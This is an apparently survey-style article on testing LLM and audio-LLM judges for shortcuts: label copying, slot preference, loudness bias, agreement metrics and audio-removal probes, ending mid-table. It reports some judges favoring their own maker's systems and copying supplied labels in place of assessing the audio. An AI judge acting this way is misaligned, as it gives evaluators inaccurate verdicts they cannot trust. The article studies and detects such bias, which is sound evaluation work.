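# Shortcut probes for LLM and audio-LLM judges

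## Model judges and the shortcuts open to them

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score an output or to choose the better of two. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a translation or a clip of synthetic speech. For speech, the judge is often a large audio-language model (LALM), which takes audio and text as input and answers in text. Developers use judges where they would otherwise pay people to read or listen. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had collected thousands of human votes on chatbot answers, found that kind of evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and tested whether GPT-4 could replace the voters. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

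Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write a judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ). The Cs are the candidates and R is the result, which can be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best. Judging is pointwise when n = 1 and pairwise when n = 2. The formula leaves out the prompt, although many of the possible errors in judging come from it.

The expense that Zheng and colleagues complained of has long been a problem in speech evaluation too. The standard measure there is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a clip on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). In *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation*, Kokkinis, Kakoulidis and colleagues (2026) describe the problem from inside Samsung, where a voice system changes continuously, each change can produce thousands of audio files, and a round of human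 ratings takes days. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, also call listening tests too slow and expensive to run at every stage of development.

An earlier remedy was to train a neural network to predict the MOS from the audio. Such predictors take little compute to run, but they return a single number that doesn't explain what was wrong with the clip, and they often do poorly on speech unlike their training data. The main advantages of an LALM, more than accuracy, are that an evaluator can change the property under judgment by rewriting the prompt and that it needs much less human annotation. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports under 0.2 hours of annotation for its prompted judge, against 25 to 650 hours for three trained predictors. On pairs of synthetic Thai clips, the prompted judge chose the better one 64.0% of the time and the predictors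 53.5% to 62.5%. On English clips from SOMOS, a large collection of rated synthetic speech, the predictors were clearly more accurate, at 77.5% to 85.0% against 71.0%.

Reports on new speech systems now use model judges alongside human listeners. *TontaubeV1* (2026), on a text-to-speech model, includes a listening study and a pairwise comparison by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the same 400 passages. Listeners preferred the new system to a competitor in 70.25% of choices. The judge also favored the new system, by a wider margin, with a score of 82.1% for prosody (rhythm, intonation and pacing). In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) had trained linguists mark 860 utterances on ten dimensions of perceived speech, then ran four MOS predictors and four LALM judges on the same utterances. Neither class reliably caught the range of errors that people could hear, which is a reason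 not to rely on either one alone.

### Four protocols

A protocol specifies what a judge receives, in what format, and what it must return. Four protocols are common, and each gives the judge something besides the item it is evaluating.

In pointwise scoring, the model receives one clip and returns a number. In their final prompt, Kokkinis and colleagues ask the model to rate how natural the speech sounds and how good the recording is, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), with decimals allowed. The wording of the scale and any worked examples provide only slight extra cues, but the examples can still cause errors. When Kokkinis and colleagues put 25 clips with their true MOS in the prompt, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct repeated scores from the examples instead of rating the new clip.

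In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two candidates and picks the better one. For speech quality, Manakul and colleagues used the message "Please analyze which of the two recordings is better (has better speech quality)" and required a short explanation followed by a label, 1 or 2. The extra cue is the slot, A or B, that each candidate occupies. Audio adds another cue, because the evaluator can either join the two clips into one stream (concatenated input) or pass them as separate files (native input). Evaluators accept these complications because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a direct comparison can reveal differences too small to show in separate scores. They also note that the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of systems, so 13 systems make 78 pairings.

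When a judge is given a reference label, the prompt states an answer alongside the item. A prompt for speech might read, "The reference emotion for this clip is sad. Listen to the clip and name the speaker's emotion." The label is an extra cue, and so is its position, because it could also appear after the question, in the system instruction or in the rubric. References are meant to make judging more accurate. In a small trial by Zheng and colleagues on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. But a judge that has learned to rely on correct references may rely on them just as much when they are wrong.

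The fourth protocol replaces the audio with a blueprint, a structured text description of the clip. (An evaluator can also supply both.) It comes from Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, whose system TRACE works in two stages. Off-the-shelf tools first transcribe each clip and measure it; a text-only language model then reads the measurements and judges. One of their blueprints, for a voice assistant's reply, contains among other fields:

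- a transcript of the reply, made by a speech recogniser
- emotion: neutral 1.0, every other emotion 0.0
- accent similarity: US 0.691, Canada 0.427, England 0.264
- overall audio quality: 4.31 out of 5
- mean pitch 139.38 Hz; loudness −18.78 LUFS (a standard unit of perceived loudness)
- speech rate: about 170 words a minute

The prompt contains an explanation of the fields, the user's original request and a blueprint for each of two replies. The judge compares the replies on content, on voice quality, and on tone and delivery. Judging the SpeakBench test set this way cost $4.16 with GPT-4o, compared with $12.53 with the audio itself.

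The emotion line in that list is a specialist label, the output of a separate classifier for one attribute (the property to be judged). TRACE uses it as one of many pieces of evidence for a broader comparison. If the evaluator asks the judge for the emotion, the judge can copy that line and ignore the pitch and loudness figures.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. In their toy example, a network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have classified these pictures by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location.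 It used location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures could not show which rule it had learned, but its performance fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes.

The same paper describes a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia from X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise individual hospital systems, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each.

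A shortcut is a cue that changes a judge's verdict without being valid evidence for the attribute being judged. Some of these cues are in the recording. Huo and colleagues call them acoustic shortcuts and include cues that are relevant but that a judge weighs far more heavily than listeners do. Their plainest example is loudness, which can be tested by making a clip 6 decibels louder, changing nothing else, and checking whether the judge now prefers it. Other cues come from the protocol, where an evaluator has introduced them. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studies these protocol cues. They differ somewhat from the star-and-moon example, in which the network learned a misleading pattern over many training examples, because a judge can use a cue that it first encounters in the prompt.

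Whether a cue is valid depends on the attribute being judged. Huo and colleagues argue that a judge should not favor louder clips, because turning up the volume changes neither the words nor the underlying speech. This seems right for a judge that ranks speech systems, since a developer could otherwise raise a system's rank by making its output louder. Human listeners in their comparison also preferred the louder clip, at a rate of 0.612 where 0.5 is indifference, so one could argue that a judge meant to predict listeners should share the preference. For other attributes, loudness is valid evidence. Of the 82 spoken instructions in SpeakBench, 28 call for particular changes of volume, pitch or speed, and a judge of those replies should respond to loudness.

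### Two kinds of probe

A probe is a controlled change to the input for which an evaluator knows in advance how a valid judge would behave. An invariance probe makes a change that should not affect the verdict, such as rewording the rubric, inserting a false label or raising the volume. A sensitivity probe makes a change that should affect it, such as replacing the better clip with a noisy copy, or a happy recording with an angry one when the attribute is emotion. Park and colleagues include both requirements when they ask for a verdict "stable under irrelevant changes and grounded in the audio".

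A judge that always answers "A" shows why an evaluator needs both invariance probes and probes that should change the verdict. It answers A whether the false hint that clip B is better appears in the prompt or the system instruction, and it still answers A when the rubric is completely rewritten. It therefore passes every invariance probe that changes only labels or wording, and scores better on them than a judge that listens closely but occasionally follows a false hint. But it also answers A when heavy noise is added to clip A, which should change the verdict to B.

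Kokkinis and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct pairs of clips with known MOS, and it systematically chose the first clip regardless of their order or difference in quality. The equivalent shortcut in pointwise scoring is to give every clip nearly the same score. The model came close to doing this too, with scores that stayed above 4.5 out of 5 under direct instructions.

Swapping the two clips belongs partly to each kind, because the preferred clip should stay the same while the letter in the answer should change. The swap detects a judge that always answers "A", but not one that always picks the louder clip, since that judge's answer moves from A to B with the clip, as a valid judge's would. An invariance probe that changes only the volume would expose that judge.

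### The July 2026 audit

In July 2026, Park and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit that applies such probes to three of the four protocols: blueprint judging, judging with a reference label, and pairwise comparison. Pointwise judging from the audio alone serves as the baseline. Earlier audits of audio judges had each examined a single protocol. This one tests blueprint judging with a wrong specialist label in the blueprint, reference-label judging with a wrong label at four placements in the prompt, and pairwise comparison with a swap of the two clips, using concatenated and, where possible, native input. A valid judge should withstand each of these changes, but several of the judges took the shortcuts.

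The panel has six LALMs. Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-Audio (version 1.5) are closed. The other four have open weights: Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B in Instruct and Thinking versions, Nvidia's Audio-Flamingo-3, and Mistral's Voxtral-Small-24B. The two Qwen versions are a natural comparison because they share a base model and audio interface and differ only in their final stage of training. GPT-Audio requires audio input, so GPT-4o, an older text model, replaces it in the blueprint conditions that have no audio, and the blueprint results reported for GPT-Audio therefore mix two models.

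The audit tested all six judges on the same prompts and recordings, using native input only for judges that accept it. It covers four attributes, each with its own corpus. Three of the attributes have a specialist classifier, whose accuracy on the audit's own material is given in brackets.

| Attribute | Corpus and material | Specialist classifier | Protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | RAVDESS: 240 acted clips, 30 for each of eight emotions; also 40 clean–noisy pairs, 30 angry–neutral pairs, and pairs of identical clips | emotion2vec+ (0.80) | Blueprint, reference label, pairwise |
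| Language | FLEURS: English, French, German and Japanese, up to 60 clips of 3–15 seconds each | whisper-large-v3 (1.00) | Blueprint, reference label |
| Naturalness | BVCC: 60 pairs whose human MOS differ by at least 1.0 (1.7 on average) | None; human MOS decides | Pairwise |
| Speaker identity | VoxCeleb1: 100 triplets | ECAPA-TDNN (1.00) | Pairwise |

A triplet consists of a reference clip, another recording of the same speaker, and a clip of someone else. The judge must pick which of the last two matches the reference. The naturalness pairs are deliberately easy. The clips in each pair differ by at least one point on a five-point scale, so near-ties can't explain a judge's errors. The emotion classifier is wrong on a fifth of the clips, so a judge that copied its output would score 0.80 on emotion without using the audio.

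In the blueprint condition, the transcript is enough to identify the language but not the emotion, which matters when comparing the two attributes. Actors in RAVDESS speak only two sentences, both neutral in meaning, so a judge that reads only the transcript can expect to name the emotion correctly one time in eight. A FLEURS transcript is in the language that the judge has to name, so the judge can reject a false specialist label by reading the blueprint, without using the audio.

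## Why agreement with human labels can hide a shortcut

Before relying on a judge, developers usually test it on items labelled by people and report how closely its verdicts match those labels. This check rules out many bad judges, but a judge can match the human labels for the wrong reason, for instance by repeating a specialist label that is usually right.

### Accuracy, kappa and rank correlation

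Accuracy, which some papers call exact match, is the share of items on which the judge's answer matches the human answer. It counts every item equally, so it doesn't show whether a judge with an accuracy of 0.80 makes scattered errors or makes them all on one emotion or one system's voice. It also counts lucky guesses as correct.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI research agents, provides an example with two judge models instead of a judge and a person. The models gave pass-or-fail verdicts on the same 9,874 checklist items and agreed on 92.76% of them. One passed 82% of the items and the other 88%, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance, and kappa is 0.717.

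Kappa corrects only for how often each label occurs, so it doesn't detect copying. The emotion clips in the July 2026 audit cover eight emotions equally, so chance agreement is 1/8. Any judge with an accuracy of 0.80 on those clips has a kappa of (0.80 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.77, whether it listened to them or copied a label.

Kappa exposes a judge that always answers "A" if the better candidate is in each slot equally often, because that judge is right half the time and its kappa is 0. RewardBench, a common test for text judges, originally had the better answer in slot A every time, so the same judge would have perfect accuracy. Kappa can't distinguish good judges from bad ones on that layout, because it is 0 for every judge that makes any mistake. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had predicted kappas of at most 0.05 on RewardBench because of this layout.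 After they randomised the slots, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

The same study compares exact match with kappa for 21 text judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. Exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, an exact match of 0.85 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77, but they report about 0.48. They leave out items that people called ties when they compute exact match, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. An evaluator who reports both measures should compute them on the same items.

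Rank correlation applies to whole systems. The evaluator turns the judge's verdicts into a win rate for each system, ranks the systems, and compares this ranking with the human one. Spearman's coefficient is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both coefficients are 1 for identical rankings.

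Manakul and colleagues report a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.912 between their best judge and people on the 13 systems in SpeakBench. The squared differences in rank add up to 32, and half of that comes from one system, a pipeline of speech recogniser, Llama 3 and speech synthesiser, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked third. That error would matter to a developer choosing between the pipeline and the systems people ranked above it, but it hardly shows in a coefficient of 0.91.

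Rank correlation also does not measure how strict a judge is. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, changing the judge raised or lowered the systems' scores but preserved their order. The number of answers that reached the pass mark of 50 out of 100 could therefore differ between judges, and rank correlation would not show the difference.

### The copying case

A small calculation shows how well copying can hide. Suppose that the prompt contains a label that is right with probability s. With probability c the judge copies it, and otherwise it listens and is right with probability a. Its expected agreement with the human labels is then

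agreement = c·s + (1 − c)·a

This illustration is not fitted to any judge. It assumes the judge copies right and wrong labels equally often and ignores the label completely when it listens.

Let s be 0.80, the accuracy of the audit's emotion classifier. A judge that always copies the classifier's label scores 0.80, and so does a judge that always listens and hears the emotion correctly 80% of the time. Every mixture of the two also scores 0.80, because c drops out of the formula when s and a are equal, so a larger test set won't separate them. If the evaluator replaces every classifier label with a wrong one, every copied verdict is wrong and agreement becomes (1 − c)·a. The judge that always copies then falls to 0, one that copies half the time falls to 0.40, and one that always listens stays at 0.80.

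Copying a supplied emotion label raises a judge's agreement with human labels if the supplied label is more accurate than the judge's own answer. A judge that identifies the right emotion from the audio in 30% of clips would score 0.30 without copying, but 0.75 if, in 90% of clips, it copied labels that were 80% accurate. A developer who chose the prompt with the highest agreement would therefore choose the one that caused more copying. Real judges can behave as if they copy every label. When Park and colleagues gave six judges a blueprint without audio, five scored 0.80 with the classifier's labels and 0 with wrong ones.

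The copier is the more useful judge for that set of clips, since 0.75 agreement is better than 0.30. But the developer could get 0.80 from the classifier alone, at lower cost, and would know that the number measured the classifier's agreement. The copier's agreement also depends on the classifier staying accurate. If the classifier makes errors on a new synthetic voice, the copier will repeat them, and the developer may mistake them for independent judgments.

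Agreement between judges is an even weaker safeguard. Two full copiers that read the same labels agree on every clip, including the 20% where the label is wrong. Two listeners with an accuracy of 0.80 would agree on only about 65% of clips if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the other seven emotions, so the copiers look far more reliable by this measure. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on the legal work of magistrates, reports a concordance of 0.984 among four judges' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings, and suggests that the judges are responding to "genuine quality differences". That may be true, but four judges that all favored longer answers could produce the same number.

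### The ranking case

Slot preference can leave a ranking intact even when many individual verdicts are worthless. Suppose that a share L of a judge's verdicts go to a fixed slot whatever the clips contain, and that every system appears equally often in both slots. Each system wins half of those comparisons because of its position. If a valid judge would give a system a win rate of w, this judge gives it

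observed win rate = L/2 + (1 − L)·w

If four systems have win rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a judge with L = 0.6 produces observed win rates of 0.62, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.38. The order is unchanged and both rank correlations are 1, although the judge ignored the content in 60% of its verdicts. Even if all its other verdicts were right, it would be right on only 70% of pairs. This example is also illustrative and assumes that L is the same for every pair, whereas real judges tend to follow the slot more when the candidates are close.

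The ranking depends on each system appearing equally often in each slot. Suppose the judge prefers slot A, and the second-best system appears there in 43% of its comparisons and the third-best in 57%. Their observed win rates become 0.498 and 0.502, so the third-best system ranks above the second-best.

Even with balanced orders, slot preference can lead to wrong rankings when systems are close and samples are small, because it shrinks the gaps between systems' win rates without shrinking the sampling error proportionally. In the example, the gap between the middle two systems falls from 0.20 to 0.08. With 100 independent comparisons per system, each in one random order, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 0.07. The chance of ranking those two systems wrongly therefore rises from roughly 1 in 500 to 1 in 8. Bringing it back down to 1 in 500 would take about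 six times as many comparisons.

Judges that agree with human labels about equally often can differ greatly in how much they favor one answer slot. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar exact match (0.829 and 0.825) and kappa (0.447 and 0.437). Over balanced orders, Pro's rate of choosing slot A was within 0.002 of one half, while Flash's was off by 0.125. A developer who compared only agreement with human labels would have had little reason to prefer Pro.

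### Rankings and verdicts in AudioJudge

AudioJudge (Manakul et al., preprint 2025, conference paper 2026) tested GPT-4o-Audio as a judge. With basic prompting, the model's ranking of chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.902 with the human ranking, but its accuracy on two tasks comparing pairs of recordings was slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. In one task, it heard a recording of a word from Wiktionary and another by a speech model, and had to decide whether the pronunciations matched. It was right on 46.0% of 200 pairs, while human annotators scored 69.5%. In the other, it had to pick the faster of two utterances by the same speaker. It was right on 46.9% of 187 pairs, while human annotators scored 77.8%.

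These are different tasks, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. For the ranking, the researchers took written chatbot conversations that people had already voted on and converted them to speech, using a random voice for each item. They prompted the judge to consider only the content. A judge could do this well from the words alone, and GPT-4o-Audio did. On the full set of 7,800 items, its ranking correlation was 0.973 from the audio and 0.974 from a speech recogniser's transcript.

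The results therefore show that a high correlation on a speech benchmark is no evidence that a judge can hear pronunciation or tempo. Nobody ranked systems for pronunciation, so the results don't show that a judge can rank them correctly while failing on individual pairs. They don't establish a shortcut either, because a judge that can't hear the difference would also score near 50%. Part of the failure came from the input format, since concatenated input raised pronunciation accuracy to 66.0%.

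A fairer comparison measures accuracy and ranking on the same items. On the 7,800 spoken chatbot items, GPT-4o-Audio matched the human verdict (first, second or tie) only 55.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, yet its ranking of the systems still had a correlation of 0.973 with the human ranking. Qwen2-Audio matched the human verdict 32.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and had a ranking correlation of 0.615. Over thousands of items, even a slight tendency to favor the better system can produce a recognisable ranking.

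GPT-4o-Audio did this despite preferring long answers. When people had called a tie and one answer was at least five tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word), it chose the longer answer in 49.3% of cases and the shorter in 37.9%. Manakul and colleagues give two reasons why the ranking survived: the preference mainly affects close pairs, with ties making up only about 20% of the data, and it doesn't favor particular systems. The second reason would not hold if one system usually gave longer answers than the others.

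### Is a correct ranking enough?

Many evaluators use judges only to decide which system is best, and they can defend aggregate agreement by arguing that wrong verdicts don't matter if they cancel out. Several studies of text judges are consistent with this. In *ProactBench* (2026), kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.35 to 0.46, but their rankings of the tested models correlated at 0.64 to 0.89. In *ARE-bench*, one judge passed 648 items that the other failed, and the reverse happened 67 times, but the two judges' rankings still correlated at 0.96. But these figures compare judges with each other, so they can't show that any of the rankings was right.

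Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the defence against human votes. They took 4,000 single-turn battles between nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for one. Five judges from three companies assessed every battle in both orders, and if a judge chose different systems in the two orders, its verdict counted as a tie. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results, although they later dropped one of six planned judges. They predicted that the judges would agree poorly with the human votes on individual battles (median kappa below 0.6) but rank the systems well (median Kendall's tau above 0.8).

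| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | System pairs in a different order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

The verdicts were as poor as expected, with a median kappa of 0.22. The rankings were good for two judges and bad for one, and the median tau of 0.67 was lower than predicted. The kappas look somewhat worse than they should because Han and Kim kept only battles in which the voter had chosen a winner, so each judge's ties, 12% to 22% of its verdicts, all counted as disagreements. A single user's vote is also a noisy standard, and it measures preference, not correctness.

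The top two rows support the defence. Flash-Lite and Haiku had low kappas, but their rankings were close to the human one. For 22 of the 23 system pairs where the human preference was at least 0.1 from an even split, 25 verdicts were enough to recover that preference at least 95% of the time. But without human votes, a developer couldn't tell that Flash-Lite's ranking deserved more trust than Luna's.

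More verdicts from the same judge often didn't help. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to converge on the human preference for 6 of the 23 pairs, Opus for 8 and Luna for 16. Repetition reduces random variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated identical comparisons 50 times on 29 tasks and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. A majority vote over 11 trials was enough to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. But a judge with a consistent bias repeats it on every trial. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and one of the strongest slot preferences measured.

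Biases for or against particular systems damage a ranking most, because swapping the order doesn't cancel them. Han and Kim found that Opus and Sonnet scored Anthropic's systems higher than the voters did, and placed Claude Opus 4 fourth while the voters placed it seventh. Luna, an OpenAI model, favored Anthropic's systems even more strongly, and Haiku disfavored them. These preferences could not be detected from the rankings alone, because every judge's observed tau was within the range that randomly placed errors would produce. With only nine systems, tau can't be used to distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

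Even a highly accurate judge can rank the wrong system first if its errors favor one system. Suppose people prefer system Y to system X in 52% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 95% of pairs but makes all its errors in X's favor. X's win rate rises from 48% to 53%, which puts it ahead of Y. In speech, a preference for louder clips could have this effect.

An evaluator without human labels may try to catch such errors by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 system pairs where the human preference was statistically significant. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the human conclusion on 22 pairs, but both got the same pair wrong, so combining them did not help. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's errors, leaving 7 right conclusions out of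 8, but it left the other 15 pairs undecided. The second judge helped screen out a bad one, but agreement between two judges did not guarantee that their conclusion was right.

It is also hard to tell whether judges share a bias. On battles where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all chose a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. A shared shortcut could explain this, but so could voters with unusual tastes, and one vote per battle is not enough to tell which.

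The defence therefore holds only for a fairly narrow use. A ranking can be right despite many wrong verdicts if the systems are well separated, the orders are balanced and the judge's errors are unrelated to which system produced an answer. Developers comparing successive versions of one voice system often need to detect small differences, and a new version can change the loudness or length of the output along with its quality. Others use single verdicts to filter recordings or decide whether a clip is acceptable, and there each wrong verdict matters, however good the ranking is.

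## Testing whether the verdict depends on the audio

Agreement with human labels does not show whether a speech judge used the recording. An evaluator can test this directly by changing only the audio in the prompt. One test removes the audio or replaces it with another clip. Another uses recordings in which the words suggest one answer and the voice suggests another. A third changes a property of the sound, such as loudness, that should not affect the verdict.

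### Removing or replacing the audio

In the removal test, the evaluator gives the judge the same items with and without the audio. Without audio, a valid judge should either decline to answer or do no better than chance. Accuracy above chance means that something in the prompt gives away the answer. Some evaluators send a silent file instead, but silence can itself change a model's answers. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, and they left the audio out altogether.

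They tested eight LALMs on three benchmarks of questions about speech, music and other sounds. The table gives average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Guessing | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept after subtracting guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 60.5% | 29% |
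| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72.1% | 42% |

The finding that models keep 60–72% of their accuracy without audio includes correct guesses. A model that answered MMAU at random would keep 36% of the average score. The last column subtracts the guessing rate from the accuracies with and without audio before dividing. The result is smaller, but still large for questions that supposedly require listening. One MMAU question asks for the source of "the moo sound", which anyone can answer without hearing it. The position of the right answer can also reveal it. In *Listen-to-Reason*, Mousavi, Ravanelli and Subakan (2026) found that option (a) was correct for 97% of MMAU-Pro's questions on spatial audio, and they shuffled the options before using the benchmark.

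Models varied widely in how much they exploited such cues. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 kept 81.2% of its accuracy, while DeSTA-2.5 kept 43.1% and scored only three points above guessing. These were question-answering tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about judges, whose prompts usually contain a rubric instead of a list of possible sounds. The same procedure works for judges, however, and is most useful for protocols that supply a blueprint or reference label with the audio. The audio-only baseline in the July 2026 audit is the opposite condition.

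A drop in accuracy without the audio doesn't show how much of the clip the model used. Foo and colleagues cut each clip into two to five equal parts and asked the question about each part separately. Of the questions that a model could answer only with audio, it got just 3.0–4.2% wrong on every part. This probably understates how many questions need the whole clip, because one right answer on any part was enough to count a question as not needing it, and a model guessing among four options would be right at least once in five tries 76% of the time. The same procedure could show whether a fault near the end of a clip affects the score from a judge of speech quality.

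A verdict can also depend on the audio but not on the feature being judged. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) tests whether models can tell from the voice that a speaker is in pain. On emotionally neutral sentences, every model performed at chance, even with 20 labelled examples. Most answered "no pain" almost every time, but OpenAI's gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85.0% of the clips from speakers who were not in pain. Models rarely gave that answer from transcripts of the same sentences, so a removal test would show that the audio changed gpt-realtime's verdicts, although the change had nothing to do with pain.

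Replacing the clip tests a more specific prediction than removing the clip does. If the evaluator swaps a sad recording for a happy one, a valid judge of emotion should answer "happy". Replacement also works for models that refuse a request with no audio, such as GPT-Audio.

In October 2026, Mousavi and colleagues used a form of this control that swapped the description instead of the recording. Their system turns a clip into a list of labels, such as "speech gender: female voice", for a text-only model to read. To check the labels, they had three audio judges (Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3) listen to 1,200 clips and rate from 1 to 5 how well the labels fitted. The judges also rated labels taken from a clip in a different category, such as music labels for a recording of speech. Each judge rated the clip's own labels higher on 97–99% of items.

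This is good evidence that the judges used the audio. The swapped labels were real labels of other clips in the same sample, so a judge that ignored the recording probably wouldn't have rated them lower. But the contrast was easy, with less than 1% overlap on average between the two sets of labels. A judge that can tell speech from music could pass, but might still not be able to tell a sad voice from a tired one. A harder version would take the swapped labels from a clip of the same speaker saying the same sentence, so that only the attribute being judged differs.

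The control also showed that Audio Flamingo 3 rated even the swapped labels above 3 on average, although the prompt defined 3 as capturing the main content with several mismatches. The model could compare two descriptions of a clip, but accepting every description rated 3 or higher would have meant accepting many that belonged to other recordings.

### Judging from the transcript

A judge can use the audio but ignore the voice, because the recording also contains the words. An evaluator can check for this by comparing verdicts from the audio with verdicts from an exact transcript. If the voice matters to the attribute being judged and the judge uses it, the verdicts should differ, and those from the audio should be better.

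Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, made this comparison for judges that score the safety of spoken dialogues from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). They started with 100 safe dialogues and replaced one turn at a time with an unsafe one, at five levels of severity, to produce 24,000 variants. Their measure of sensitivity is

sensitivity = min (s₀ − sᵢ), for i = 1, …, 5

where s₀ is the judge's average score for the safe dialogues and sᵢ its average at severity i. A negative value means that at some level of severity the judge scored the unsafe dialogues as safer than the originals.

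| Judge | Transcript | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2-10B | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.037 | −0.064 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | −0.015 | 0.011 | −0.114 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −0.126 | −0.158 | −0.109 |

Adding audio to the transcript raised sensitivity for three judges and lowered it for three, mostly by amounts within the margin of error. Gemini did equally well from the transcript and from the audio. This could be because it recognises the words and ignores how the speaker says them, or because tone rarely mattered to safety in these dialogues, so the equal scores don't establish a shortcut.

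The values are not very stable. In a separate evaluation across the whole corpus, Ivry and Watanabe report a sensitivity of 0.229 for Qwen2-Audio with transcripts, compared with −0.015 in the table, and MERaLiON does best in that evaluation with audio alone. Their conclusion that no input is best for every judge still holds, but a developer could not use the table to choose an input.

The source of the transcript also matters. A text-only judge, Llama-3.1-8B, had a sensitivity of 0.457 with exact transcripts and 0.282 with transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper-Large, which got only about 2% of words wrong. If an evaluator replaces the audio with a recogniser's transcript and the result drops, they therefore can't tell whether the missing voice or the transcription errors are responsible.

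To isolate the voice, Ivry and Watanabe reversed the audio in 160-millisecond segments, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves the timing and the rise and fall in energy. Prosody still affected MERaLiON's sensitivity (−0.055 with clear speech, −0.088 with unintelligible speech), while its effect on Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 was close to zero. MERaLiON evidently responded to something other than the words, and the negative sign suggests that this made it slightly worse at detecting unsafe turns.

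### Setting words against tone

A conflict test uses recordings in which the words and the voice express different emotions, to show which one a judge relies on. Most recordings of emotional speech can't show this because the two agree. Someone who says "I'm furious" usually sounds furious. The evaluator counts how many verdicts match the voice, the words, or neither. A valid judge of emotional tone should follow the voice. The separate counts help distinguish a judge that can't detect tone, whose errors will be scattered, from one that relies on the words, whose errors will match them.

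Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark, LISTEN, around this idea. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion in four conditions:

- neutral words spoken with varying emotion, such as "It's eleven o'clock" (3,428 questions)
- words and tone that match (3,155)
- words and tone that conflict, mostly sarcasm (381)
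- sounds with no words, such as laughter and sighs (975)

The questions are closer to judging than those in the no-audio study, since a pointwise judge of emotion also names the speaker's emotion. The table shows the five audio models' accuracy, in percent, when they received only the recording.

| Model | Neutral words | Matching words | Conflicting words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 15.7 |
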